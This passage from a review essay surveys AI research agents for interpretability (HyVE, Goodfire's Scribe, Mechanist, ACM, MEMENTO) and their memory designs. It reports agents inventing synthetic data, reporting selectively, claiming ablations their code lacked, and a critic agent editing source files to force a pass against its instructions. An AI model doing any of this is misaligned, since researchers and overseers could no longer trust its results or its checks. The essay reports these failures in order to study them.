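where r′ contains the same numbers in random order. Both systems became much less accurate when α rose above 0.7, so they weren't relying on memory alone. They lost little accuracy at lower noise levels, but this is only weak evidence of memorisation. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name, that name still has at least 0.45 when α is 0.5. The misplaced attention usually lands on a different word in each prompt, so the real pattern remains visible across ten prompts.

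The tie therefore leaves open whether the agent's experiments would help on a circuit that Claude couldn't remember or guess.

### How much the groupings varied

Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times, giving fifteen groupings per circuit. They report substantial variation between runs, both in agreement with the human accounts and on a measure that doesn't use those accounts.

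For that measure, they swapped the weights of two heads and recorded how much the model's output changed. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. Let a be a head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and a grouping's score is the average over its heads. A higher score means more coherent groups.

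On the acronym circuit, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 ± 0.17. The best scored 0.30, above the human grouping's 0.16. On the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 ± 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the human grouping and −0.28 for random groups.

A researcher could use this score to choose the best of several groupings without knowing the right answer, but this wouldn't work on every circuit. The rank correlation between the score and agreement with the human grouping was 0.74 for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small, but only 0.03 for the one in Pythia-160M. The fifteen groupings also aren't independent, because each set of five starts from the same descriptions and inherits the same mistakes.

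### Carrying refuted hypotheses into the next round

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorisation by building a benchmark from less familiar circuits. The benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers whose circuits contain 163 components in total. Each transformer carries out a short program, such as counting or sorting, so the researchers know what every component does.

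The HyVE agent observes a component's activations, writes one hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. It then decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, with instructions to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. A rejected hypothesis goes into the next prompt, and HyVE has to address why that hypothesis failed before proposing another. This takes only a few sentences of context and makes HyVE less likely to return to an idea it has already ruled out.

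HyVE allows three rounds per component. Its prompt lists the components already validated, so later investigations can build on earlier ones, whereas Haklay and colleagues' agent starts from scratch each time.

In one of the transformers, the output at each position is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined the MLP in the first layer. The MLP's output vector for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other tokens, which differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07. HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x".

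To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and then did the reverse. The replacements had 97% of the effect of changing the token itself in one direction and 99% in the other. The hypothesis passed in the first round and was correct.

An attention head in the next layer averages the "x" signal over all the tokens so far. In one description, HyVE correctly stated that this head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to "x" tokens, when it attends to all tokens equally. One test HyVE planned was to remove the head's usual variation and see whether the answers got worse. They would get worse whichever tokens the head attended to, so the test could support the claim about the running fraction without checking the claim about attention.

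### Scores on the benchmark

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the descriptions of components and of each transformer's overall task, and the lower of their two scores counted. Human raters scored the validation plans for 17 components on a scale of 0 to 2. The other scores are percentages.

| Model running HyVE | Role category | Component description | Overall task | Code that ran | Validation plan | API cost per circuit |
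|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 | 1.71 | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 | 1.24 | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 | 1.41 | $0.40 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 | 0.71 | none (self-hosted) |

Choosing the right role category is easier than having five options suggests. The most common category is "mapper" for MLPs and "aggregator" for attention heads, and always choosing these would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely better than that, and Claude's 79% is a modest improvement. The description scores are a better measure of what the agents understood.

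Most failures came after the hypothesis stage. Human raters gave the three commercial models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for how well their hypotheses followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape and misuse of the supplied functions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were less likely to settle the question.

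If no hypothesis passes within three rounds, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. The prompts for the final steps refer only to "validated hypotheses", so a hypothesis that failed its test may appear in the circuit summary as if it had passed.

HyVE's tests seem to help. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation loop, accuracy on the overall task fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude. It fell by three points with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen. With 84 tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, so these smaller drops could be due to chance. When the researchers ran HyVE three times on 31 of the circuits, average results were fairly stable, and task accuracy had a standard deviation of at most five points.

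HyVE's contexts also stayed small. With Claude, it used about 212,000 input tokens per component, counting repeated text. Each investigation takes at least five calls, so the average call had at most about 42,000 input tokens.

We can't tell from these results whether dividing a circuit works better than one long run. In their closest comparison, Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same information about 31 of the circuits but not HyVE's fixed procedure. Both systems identified 76.7% of the tasks. But these circuits had fewer than two components on average, so there was little to divide.

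Task accuracy also doesn't require much understanding of the components. Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four of them it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

### Keeping competing hypotheses

HyVE stops when one hypothesis passes, so it may never consider another that fits equally well. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's feature-explaining agent keeps several hypotheses and compares them. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. When the agent revises a hypothesis, the new version must differ from earlier attempts in meaning and structure. If two clearly different explanations do about equally well on its seven measures, the agent reports both.

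This happened with a Gemma feature whose leading explanations were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Their average ranks were 2.29 and 2.57, and the agent concluded that the feature had more than one meaning. Both explanations had perfect scores on the detection test, but the test used only five activating and five non-activating examples. Although this evidence was thin, a researcher who sees both explanations knows what to test next.

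Marin-Llobet and Ferrando divide the work by stage. One agent searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, and another explains them, reading earlier hypotheses and rankings from files. They argue that a single agent would write worse explanations because it would have to keep all the search results in its context. This is plausible given what we know about long contexts, but they don't report testing it.

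### Components that matter only when others are missing

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, uses to add three numbers (A + B + C). They worked out reference roles for ten components, and human raters compared HyVE's descriptions with them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight descriptions were correct and two partly correct, compared with six correct and three partly correct with GPT-5.4.

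Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model at identifying tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a component helped produce the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in the component's output.

HyVE's study of head 1 in layer 16 shows why it helps to carry a refuted hypothesis forward. The head attends mostly to the third number, C. HyVE, running on Claude, first proposed that the head was a main route for passing C to the end of the prompt, but removing it didn't reduce accuracy. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two other heads that carry C, and accuracy fell. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, the model got 41.4% of sums right without the other two heads and 12.1% without all three.

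An agent that tested this head on its own would probably have called it irrelevant. HyVE had to identify which other heads to remove, and may have found them in the list of validated components in its prompt.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem in the Mary and John circuit. GPT-2 Small normally scores the correct name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

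Gong and colleagues then tried to find the backups by removing one head at a time from the intact model. When they ranked heads by the size of the effect, a backup ranked above another head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed, the figure was 94%.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Haklay and colleagues' version has 18 because it leaves out the eight backup heads, so their agent never had to explain the heads that are hardest to understand separately.

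The term "backup" may itself be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a component's signal in steps instead of simply removing it. They found that the contribution E of many later components followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the normal model, and "own" and γ are constants for each later component. A component with a negative γ already opposes the signal in the normal model, and weakening the signal reduces that opposition. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the Mary and John circuit fit this pattern. An experiment that only compares the model with and without certain heads, as HyVE's did, can't distinguish a component that switches on when those heads are removed from one that was already counteracting them.

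An agent could look for interactions by testing every pair of components, but a circuit of 64 heads has 2,016 pairs. Gong and colleagues' method needs far fewer tests. After separate runs identify the main components, the agent can remove them as a group and test each remaining component again. This roughly doubles the number of removal tests, but it relies on the separate runs identifying the main components correctly.

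## Goodfire's Scribe and the notebook as a record

The circuit-explaining agents work on components that someone has already chosen, and their software selects what goes into each prompt. Scribe, an agent the interpretability company Goodfire built for its own researchers, instead writes and runs its own code on open-ended questions. It records its work in a notebook that a person or another agent can read later. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, published in October 2025, draws on several months of this work. Its main advice is to give research agents direct access to a live notebook.

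### A session that stays open

A Jupyter notebook is a file made up of cells, which hold code, its output (including plots) and written commentary. A process called the kernel runs the cells and keeps their variables in memory. An ordinary script starts from nothing on each run, so if it spends several minutes loading a model and then fails on a trivial error, the agent must fix the error and load the model again. In a notebook, the agent can fix and rerun just the failed cell because the model is still in memory.

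Scribe places a server between the language model and the kernel. According to Goodfire's *Scribe*, the documentation for the public version, this server writes all code and output, including error messages, to a notebook. The notebook's name consists of the date, the time and a short label, as in `2025-01-09-10-30_GPT-2_Experiments.ipynb`. Scribe therefore keeps failed attempts without the agent having to choose to save them, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had to decide what to pass to `remember_insight`.

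In an early test, Goodfire's researchers gave Scribe example code for loading Evo 2, a model of DNA, together with a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. They asked it to find interesting features related to known biology, and Scribe presented several in a figure. One of them, feature 2812, activates on regions of the genome containing ribosomal RNA (rRNA), which is part of the machinery that builds proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in the Evo 2 preprint, so they could tell that the result was sound. Rediscovering a known feature is weaker evidence that Scribe can find something new, and Goodfire doesn't say how many of the other features were valid.

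### What the kernel holds and what the model can use

In a session like this, the kernel can hold Evo 2, the genome and the activation of every feature at every position. None of this uses the agent's context window until the agent prints it. Printing raw activations would soon fill the window, but a line of code that finds the ten positions where feature 2812 activates most strongly takes perhaps a hundred tokens, including the output.

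The language model can still reason only with the text in its context. Suppose compaction removes the step where the agent computed the variable `scores`. The numbers are still in the kernel, and the code cell that produced them is still in the file. But the agent can't tell whether the scores cover the whole genome or a small trial sample unless it rereads that cell, and it may not realise it needs to.

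If the kernel stops, the variables are lost but the notebook file remains. One notebook tool for agents has two commands for resuming work. Glama's *start session resume notebook* describes a command that reruns every cell to restore the variables. This can take hours if the notebook contains long experiments, and may give different numbers if the code samples at random. Glama's *start session continue notebook* describes a command that copies the notebook and starts a new kernel without running anything. An agent can then read that an earlier session loaded Evo 2, try to use it, and get an error because the model isn't loaded in the new kernel.

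### History that the code doesn't show

Goodfire describes software development as more "Markovian" than research, meaning that the current state of the code is often all a developer needs. A researcher choosing the next experiment needs to know what colleagues have tried, how they interpreted the results, and which ideas they have dropped. Much of that information is in Slack threads or people's heads.

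A notebook records only part of this history. It shows that an agent ran an experiment and got a null result, but it doesn't include the conversation in which two researchers decided that the whole approach was a dead end. An agent that starts a new session the next day may propose the same approach again.

Goodfire calls long-term memory "a crucial limitation" for current agents. Developers often keep standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which an agent reads when it starts. Goodfire thinks even the best AGENTS.md can't support the continual learning a research project needs. A folder of dated notebooks holds far more detail, but somebody has to pick out the relevant ones, and reading them uses context.

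### Invented data, selective reporting and lucky bugs

A research agent has no test suite, so it has to judge when an experiment is complete, whether to accept a null result, and whether a result is too good to be true. Goodfire found that agents tend to be too optimistic. An agent that can't download a dataset may generate synthetic data and plot the trend it expected to see. Agents also describe a classifier with an F1 score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as having found "meaningful signal", or build a report around the one input in a hundred that worked. They sometimes announce a breakthrough when a bug has produced 100% accuracy.

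These errors do more damage once they are in the record. The cell that generated the synthetic data may be fifty cells above the conclusion, and a later agent that reads only the conclusion will mistake it for a real finding.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, measured how common such problems are. They built a research agent on Scribe and had it replicate ten published results and investigate ten open questions. They added ten code repositories by human researchers and checked all 30 projects against the same checklists. More than 90% failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims. The reproducibility figure overstates the problem, because agents often fixed early coding errors a few cells later.

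Unsupported conclusions are more serious, and 23.3% of the projects had them. In one project, the agent was studying the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. It reported that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, but the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent was repeating what it remembered of the published research.

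In another project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. The agent gained nothing by leaving out the sample size, but a reader of the report had no way of knowing it.

### Critic agents

Goodfire has tried several kinds of critic. One reviews an experiment after it ends. Another watches a live session through Claude Code's hooks, which run outside checks at set points, and intervenes when the agent tries to take a shortcut. In a third, a researcher discusses an ongoing session with a different model, which is how GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code. Goodfire gives examples but doesn't report how many errors the critics catch or miss.

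A critic needs access to the code as well as the report. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) describes agents that reported ablation studies that their code did not contain. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on its own list.

Tan worked with Bai and colleagues on MechEvalAgent, a critic that reruns the experiments. Its verdicts matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues limited it to the final report, or let it read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The restricted critics tended to mark too many checks as failed, probably in part because they couldn't confirm a pass.

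MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the human experts found, plus 51 that they missed. This comparison favours the agent, because it examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, while only one person examined each project. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were also co-authors of the study.

The 20 problems that only people found include a clear case of selective reporting. An agent gave a neuron's effect as +0.13, which came from a single translation task rather than the average over all tasks. Critics can also interfere with the record. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access and monitored the files for changes.

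### Several agents on one open question

Goodfire argues that giving several agents the same task makes more sense in open-ended research than in software development, where most of the duplicated work is wasted and the agents' changes may conflict. Agents given the same research question usually try different experiments, and a useful insight from one can justify running them all. If they all reach the same conclusion, Goodfire counts that as replication. Agents are also good at proposing follow-ups to a successful experiment, and these can usually run in parallel. Goodfire built a version of Scribe that works without supervision partly to support such parallel work.

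Goodfire also considers unreviewed experiments less of a burden than unreviewed software. A team that doesn't understand its own program has trouble changing it, but researchers can keep working on related questions while many notebooks are still unreviewed.

Goodfire bases this argument on experience and reports no success rates for one agent or for several, though Anthropic had already measured the gain from pooling runs in an auditing game. Agreement between copies of one model is also weaker evidence than ordinary replication, because the copies may all reproduce the same published answer from their training data.

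More runs also make it more likely that a bug will be mistaken for a breakthrough, as does testing more hypotheses within a run, and someone has to check which findings are real. Bai and colleagues' experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each project, so ten would take 22 hours. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check a project done by an agent.

### Mechanist's chain of agents

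*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides an investigation by stage, whereas the circuit-explaining agents divided it by component. A central program starts four agents in turn. Each has its own context and passes on its work as files in a shared workspace.

| Agent | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Searches 13,000 interpretability studies and a wider scientific database for relevant findings | A proposed behaviour, mechanism or use of a mechanism |
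| Experiment | Chooses data, models, methods and measures, does a quick trial, then runs the full experiment | The plan and the results |
| Verification | Checks the data and results, and tests supported conclusions under changed conditions | A record of which results are reliable |
| Iteration | Combines that record with an independent review by GPT-5.4 | A request to revise the hypothesis or the experiment |

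The verification agent checks whether it can trace each reported result to an experiment that finished. This should expose a claimed ablation that never took place, but not a plot of synthetic data, because the code that drew the plot did run. The agent therefore also has to judge whether the data are reliable. If a conclusion passes, the agent tests it again with other methods, datasets or models. The cycle ends when the results are reliable and robust or when the budget for revisions runs out.

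One of Mechanist's studies examined how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy from 86% to 34% on questions about what someone else believes. Switching off random heads made little difference. Mechanist then found comparable heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another open model. An agent at the next stage needs these figures and the location of the results, which take up far less text than the transcript of the work.

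The files also let Mechanist resume an interrupted run from the last completed stage. A global memory carries established findings, unresolved questions and unexplored directions from one round of research to the next. This memory provides part of the project history that Goodfire found missing, but it covers only what Mechanist has written down.

Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist, Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist on claims from 16 papers. The systems received only the claims and had to design experiments to test them. Human experts scored Mechanist between 83.3% and 92.2% on data use, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code. Language-model judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin.

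Wang and colleagues didn't test Mechanist without the separate contexts and the files, so it is unclear how much of this lead comes from those features. They attribute the lead over Claude Code to Mechanist's knowledge of interpretability, which comes with a library of 32 methods. In one experiment that required a particular steering method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted another.

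Even with a traceability check, errors can get into the final account. Wang and colleagues write in their main text that one experiment on unsafe laboratory advice began with a Qwen3.5-9B teacher model, but in the appendix they give it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference matters because such experiments normally start the teacher and the student from the same model. Mechanist's files may well record the right model, but readers of the paper can't tell which it was.

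### Silico

In 2026 Goodfire began selling Silico, a research platform that grew out of its internal tools. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that users can leave it working on a big question for a day or two. He named staying coherent over long investigations as one of the main problems the company is working on. On its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises an agent that "learns over time". Neither source explains what Silico stores between sessions or how its agents use it, so the memory problem that Goodfire described in 2025 has no documented solution.

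The documented improvements mainly help the people who read the record. Users can trace a result to the code that produced it, share a project, or copy someone else's and take it in a new direction. Balsam also mentioned loops of several agents that catch some of the mistakes a single agent makes, such as missing a detail that invalidates the result.

A subscription costs $1,000 a month, which Balsam said should cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week. That works out to about $23 to $46 per experiment at full use. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Silico gives much better results than Claude on long research questions, but called the difference qualitative and said he hoped to find ways to measure it.

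## Agents that compress and query their own history

No published test of the interpretability agents described so far isolates the effect of memory within a run. In 2026 researchers ran controlled tests of this kind on agents that search the web, answer questions about long texts or, in a few cases, write software. These agents don't run experiments on a model's internals, so the results are only indirect evidence about interpretability agents.

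### ACM lets the agent choose when to compress

Most agent software compresses a transcript when it reaches a set length, whatever the agent is doing at the time. In July 2026 Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, gave the agent two tools instead, `manage_context` and `query_memory`. One of their test questions asks for a restaurant that a doctoral student thanked in a dissertation. An agent working on it would use the tools like this:

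1. After several fruitless searches, the agent calls `manage_context`.
2. The software saves every message since the previous call to a file on disk. A language model then summarises those messages in at most 4,096 tokens. The summary covers established facts with their sources, candidate answers with the evidence for and against, hypotheses already ruled out, open questions and the next step.
3. The summary replaces the messages in the context window under a number, such as 3. The instructions and the original question stay in place.
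4. If the agent later needs a detail, it calls `query_memory` with the number 3 and a question. A language model reads the saved messages and returns a short list of relevant findings and dead ends, with instructions to copy numbers exactly.

Li and colleagues call this compression lossless because the originals stay on disk. But the agent gets back only what it asks for, and it won't ask unless it suspects that something is missing.

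They tested ACM on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with a 128,000-token context window. ReAct, the simplest baseline, keeps the whole transcript. ReSum and ACON summarise it at a fixed length and don't let the agent retrieve the original text. ACE keeps a file of useful lessons. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (document search) | DeepSearchQA (live web search) | SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) |
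|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57.0 | 36.7 | 48.9 |
| ReSum | 60.8 | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| ACON | 61.4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| ACE | 58.9 | 35.2 | 49.4 |
| ACM, untrained | 63.5 | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| ACM, trained | 72.7 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

Without training, ACM beat ACON by only two to three points. A lead of that size could be chance, because BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions and the score from a single set of answers has a standard error of about four points. But ACM led on all three tests.

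ACM's lead over ReAct is larger, but only ACM's prompt includes an instruction to keep searching when unsure. That difference may explain part of the rise in tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus, from 19.5 to 30.8 per question. However, Xia and colleagues found that a similar instruction hardly changed how often a larger Qwen3.5 model ended its search early.

Li and colleagues didn't test ACM without `query_memory`, so we can't tell how much the ability to retrieve originals contributed. Avoiding a full context window probably wasn't the main benefit, since the average ReAct run on BrowseComp-Plus peaked at 63,000 tokens, less than half the limit. It did matter on the restaurant question, where the trained agent worked through 222,000 tokens of history to find the answer and the base model gave up in all four of its runs.

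### Training an agent to compress at the right moment

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, almost never called either tool, so Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to use them. A larger Qwen model, which was given the correct answer, reviewed the small model's attempts. It inserted a call to compress or to query an earlier summary where the small model was repeating itself without making progress. If the small model had compressed too early, the larger one replaced that call with a new search, a document to read or a final answer. The small model then continued from that point, and training moved its word choices closer to those of the larger model.

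Li and colleagues trained the model on questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Training raised its score by 9.2 points on other questions from that benchmark, but by only 2.0 points on DeepSearchQA, which they had kept out of training. Much of what the model learned may therefore be specific to one kind of search.

As a control, they trained the same model on successful runs by GPT-5.5. It scored 62.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly below untrained ACM, so good examples of searching weren't enough. On software bugs it scored 54.2%, a little higher than with ACM training.

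Training also made the agent more consistent. Li and colleagues ran the agent four times on each question. Training modestly raised the share of questions it answered correctly at least once, and raised the share it answered correctly all four times much more.

### MEMENTO restarts the window and keeps only the notes

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) used a much smaller window and a stricter rule about what the agent keeps. The agent answers questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens, with a window that never exceeds about 20,000. It searches the book by keyword or meaning and reads the passages it finds. At any point it can call `create_notes` to record findings, mistakes and next steps.

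The agent keeps its full context after writing a note. When the window fills up, the software starts a new one that contains only the question, the instructions and the latest five notes, each at most 400 tokens long. The agent loses everything else it has read, though it can search the book again.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two variations on the restart. Context folding keeps the recent messages that the agent hasn't yet covered in a note. When the agent gives an answer with low confidence, backtracking returns it to the state just after an earlier note and lets it try again, up to four times in all. The last two attempts start from scratch.

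The base model, Qwen3-8B, tended to write the same note twice in a row. To give it better examples, Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.3, a model about 100 times larger, answer questions and kept mostly the runs that succeeded. GLM-5.3 then read each finished transcript and wrote the notes the agent should have saved along the way. Unlike an agent partway through a run, it had the whole transcript, so it could pick out the findings that turned out to matter. About 6,000 of these transcripts served as training examples.

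Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for each run:

R = λ₁F + F(Y + λ₂M + λ₃[1 − (Y − p)²])

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and shows no attempt to fool the grader, and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 for a correct answer, M is 1 if the notes follow the rules below, and p is the agent's stated confidence. The λs are fixed weights. The last term rewards the agent for being confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. The note rules require at least one note before each restart, fewer than five notes in total, some work between notes, and no two nearly identical notes, but they don't require the notes to be true.

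### How much the notes added

Zhang and colleagues tested the systems on 4,708 questions from four collections. The costs cover the whole test.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first 40,000 tokens of the book | 34.9% | $11 |
| Qwen3-8B with the note tool, folding and backtracking | 36.9% | $37 |
| After reinforcement learning only, with folding | 57.5% | $23 |
| After hindsight notes and reinforcement learning, with folding | 66.3% | $29 |
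| MEMENTO (both kinds of training, folding and backtracking) | 67.8% | $48 |
| GLM-5.3 with the note tool, folding and backtracking | 69.3% | $448 |
| GLM-5.3 with the whole book in its context | 74.3% | $1,270 |

The most useful comparison uses the same trained model with and without folding. MEMENTO answered 58.6% of questions correctly when limited to a single context window and 66.9% with folding. The 8.3-point gain includes the benefit of both reading more of the book and keeping notes. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same agent with an automatic summary in place of its notes, so the result can't show whether the notes work better than a summary.

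Folding scored only slightly higher than a complete restart, at 66.3% against 65.4%. Backtracking added one point and used 43% of the tokens. By the end of training, the agent marked only 30% to 40% of its wrong answers as doubtful, so most errors never triggered another attempt.

The hindsight examples made a larger difference. Within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning without them, the model almost stopped restarting its window, and its final accuracy was 8.8 points lower.

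GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% with the note tool. It gave an answer in the required format in only 21.4% of runs and never wrote a note, so the score is a poor measure of its ability to investigate a long text. GLM-5.3 also wrote acceptable notes in very few of the attempts that needed them. It did better with the whole book in its context window, at nearly three times the cost. The test gives no reason to prefer a small window and notes for a strong model when the evidence fits in its context window.

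One run published by Zhang and colleagues shows how an incorrect note can mislead an agent. The agent was asked where Josiah, a character in *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. It saved a note that it had verified the answer "New York", which was wrong, and then gave that answer with low confidence. The software returned it to its first note, and on the second attempt it correctly answered "Paris". If the agent had been confident in New York, nothing would have prompted it to reconsider. The first note also wrongly named Marie Corelli as the author of a novel by Elinor Glyn, and this mistake was still there at the end of the run.

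### RECON tests whether a system can combine what it remembers

An investigation also depends on linking facts and withdrawing conclusions when their evidence fails. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests this with 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens each. A program builds a graph of which evidence supports which conclusion, and a language model then turns the graph into dated log entries.

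In one murder case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug while collecting it. A system then has to drop the fingerprint match but keep the finding of cyanide in the mug, because the chemical test didn't depend on the prints.

Arya compared models that read the whole file, retrieval systems that searched it for relevant entries, and commercial and open memory systems. To set an upper limit, it also gave some models the graph itself. Most question types penalise wrong answers. Abstaining scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. The scores below are averages for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The retrieval system shown is the best overall of four, and Supermemory is the best of four memory systems.

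| Task | Whole file | Retrieval | Supermemory | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a chain of evidence | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Trace the effects of invalid evidence | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Resolve conflicting accounts | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Reason about a changed timeline | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Compare records within a time window | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
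| Recall when things happened | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| All questions | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Tokens per question | 66,000 | 7,500 | 6,400 | 87,000 |

Reading the whole file gave the best overall score apart from the graph, but used about ten times as many tokens as Supermemory. Memory systems scored highest only on questions about invalid evidence. This strength would be valuable in research, but the result is hard to interpret. People given just the relevant evidence scored only 0.32 on a sample of ten such questions, which suggests that the form of the questions may have helped the memory systems.

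Retrieval systems answered only 20.6% of questions correctly even when they had found every relevant entry, and 1.3% when they hadn't. The eight models Arya tested with the whole file averaged 14.8%, while the two models given the graph averaged 54.2%. The graph contains explicit connections between facts that a reader of the case file has to work out.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the gap between the file and the graph still suggests that an agent should record each conclusion along with what it depends on.

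### One patching result in three kinds of record

Suppose an interpretability agent is studying how a target model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The agent's leading hypothesis is that attention head 20.4 recalls which city a landmark is in. The logit lens supports this, because the head's output favours Paris.

At step 40 the agent tests the hypothesis by activation patching. It takes the head's output from a prompt about one landmark and inserts it into a run on a prompt about a landmark elsewhere, such as the Colosseum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching in this direction shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. The agent measures the model's score for the first city minus its score for the second, and calculates

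share restored = (patched − unpatched) / (original − unpatched)

If the margin is 4 in the original run, −4 in the unpatched Colosseum run and −3.6 after patching, then patching restores 0.4 / 8, or 5%, of the lost margin. Under the hypothesis, patching should restore most of it, so this result is evidence against the hypothesis.

The agent tests twelve pairs and finds an average effect of 5%. Ten pairs show no effect, and the pairs with the London Eye and the Sydney Opera House show 30% each. Both names contain the city, so a better explanation is that the head copies city names that are already in the prompt. The agent hasn't noticed this by the time its context is compressed.

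| Record | What it preserves | What a later step could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary: "Head 20.4 recalls the city. Patching effect small. Next: try more landmarks." | The hypothesis and a vague result | Treat the hypothesis as sound and look only for further support |
| Saved note: "Step 40: patched 20.4 on 12 pairs, 5% restored on average. Recall predicted most of the gap. Evidence against." | The test, the result and the failed prediction | Dismiss the head altogether, because the average hides the two exceptions |
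| The plain summary, numbered 3, with the original messages on disk | Everything, including all twelve values | Never open the originals, or ask only for the average |

A summary like the one in the first row is plausible. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that a popular agent program wrote during simulated app tasks. The program mixed what it had observed with its own plans and interpretations, and 67.7% of the items on its to-do lists had no source in the observations. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent made its mistake by carrying out a particular entry in a summary. Removing the entries without a source raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

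That filter might not catch the error here, because the claim "Head 20.4 recalls the city" has a source in the logit-lens result, even though it is the wrong interpretation of that result.

The saved note has a different weakness, which *KVMem* (2026) describes in general terms. If two different histories produce the same compressed text, an agent that has only the text can't tell them apart. For example, twelve values of 5% and the actual set of ten values of 0% and two of 30% both become "5% on average". The agent can see the difference only by asking for the original values.

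Even with the originals in view, the agent could overstate the result. The test doesn't show that head 20.4 is unnecessary, because several heads may have to act together to restore the answer. The opposite experiment, inserting the head's output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, can also mislead if backup heads compensate, as some do in the Mary and John circuit. Either mistake is more likely if the record leaves out the direction of the patch.

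### An agent can keep the evidence and still ignore it

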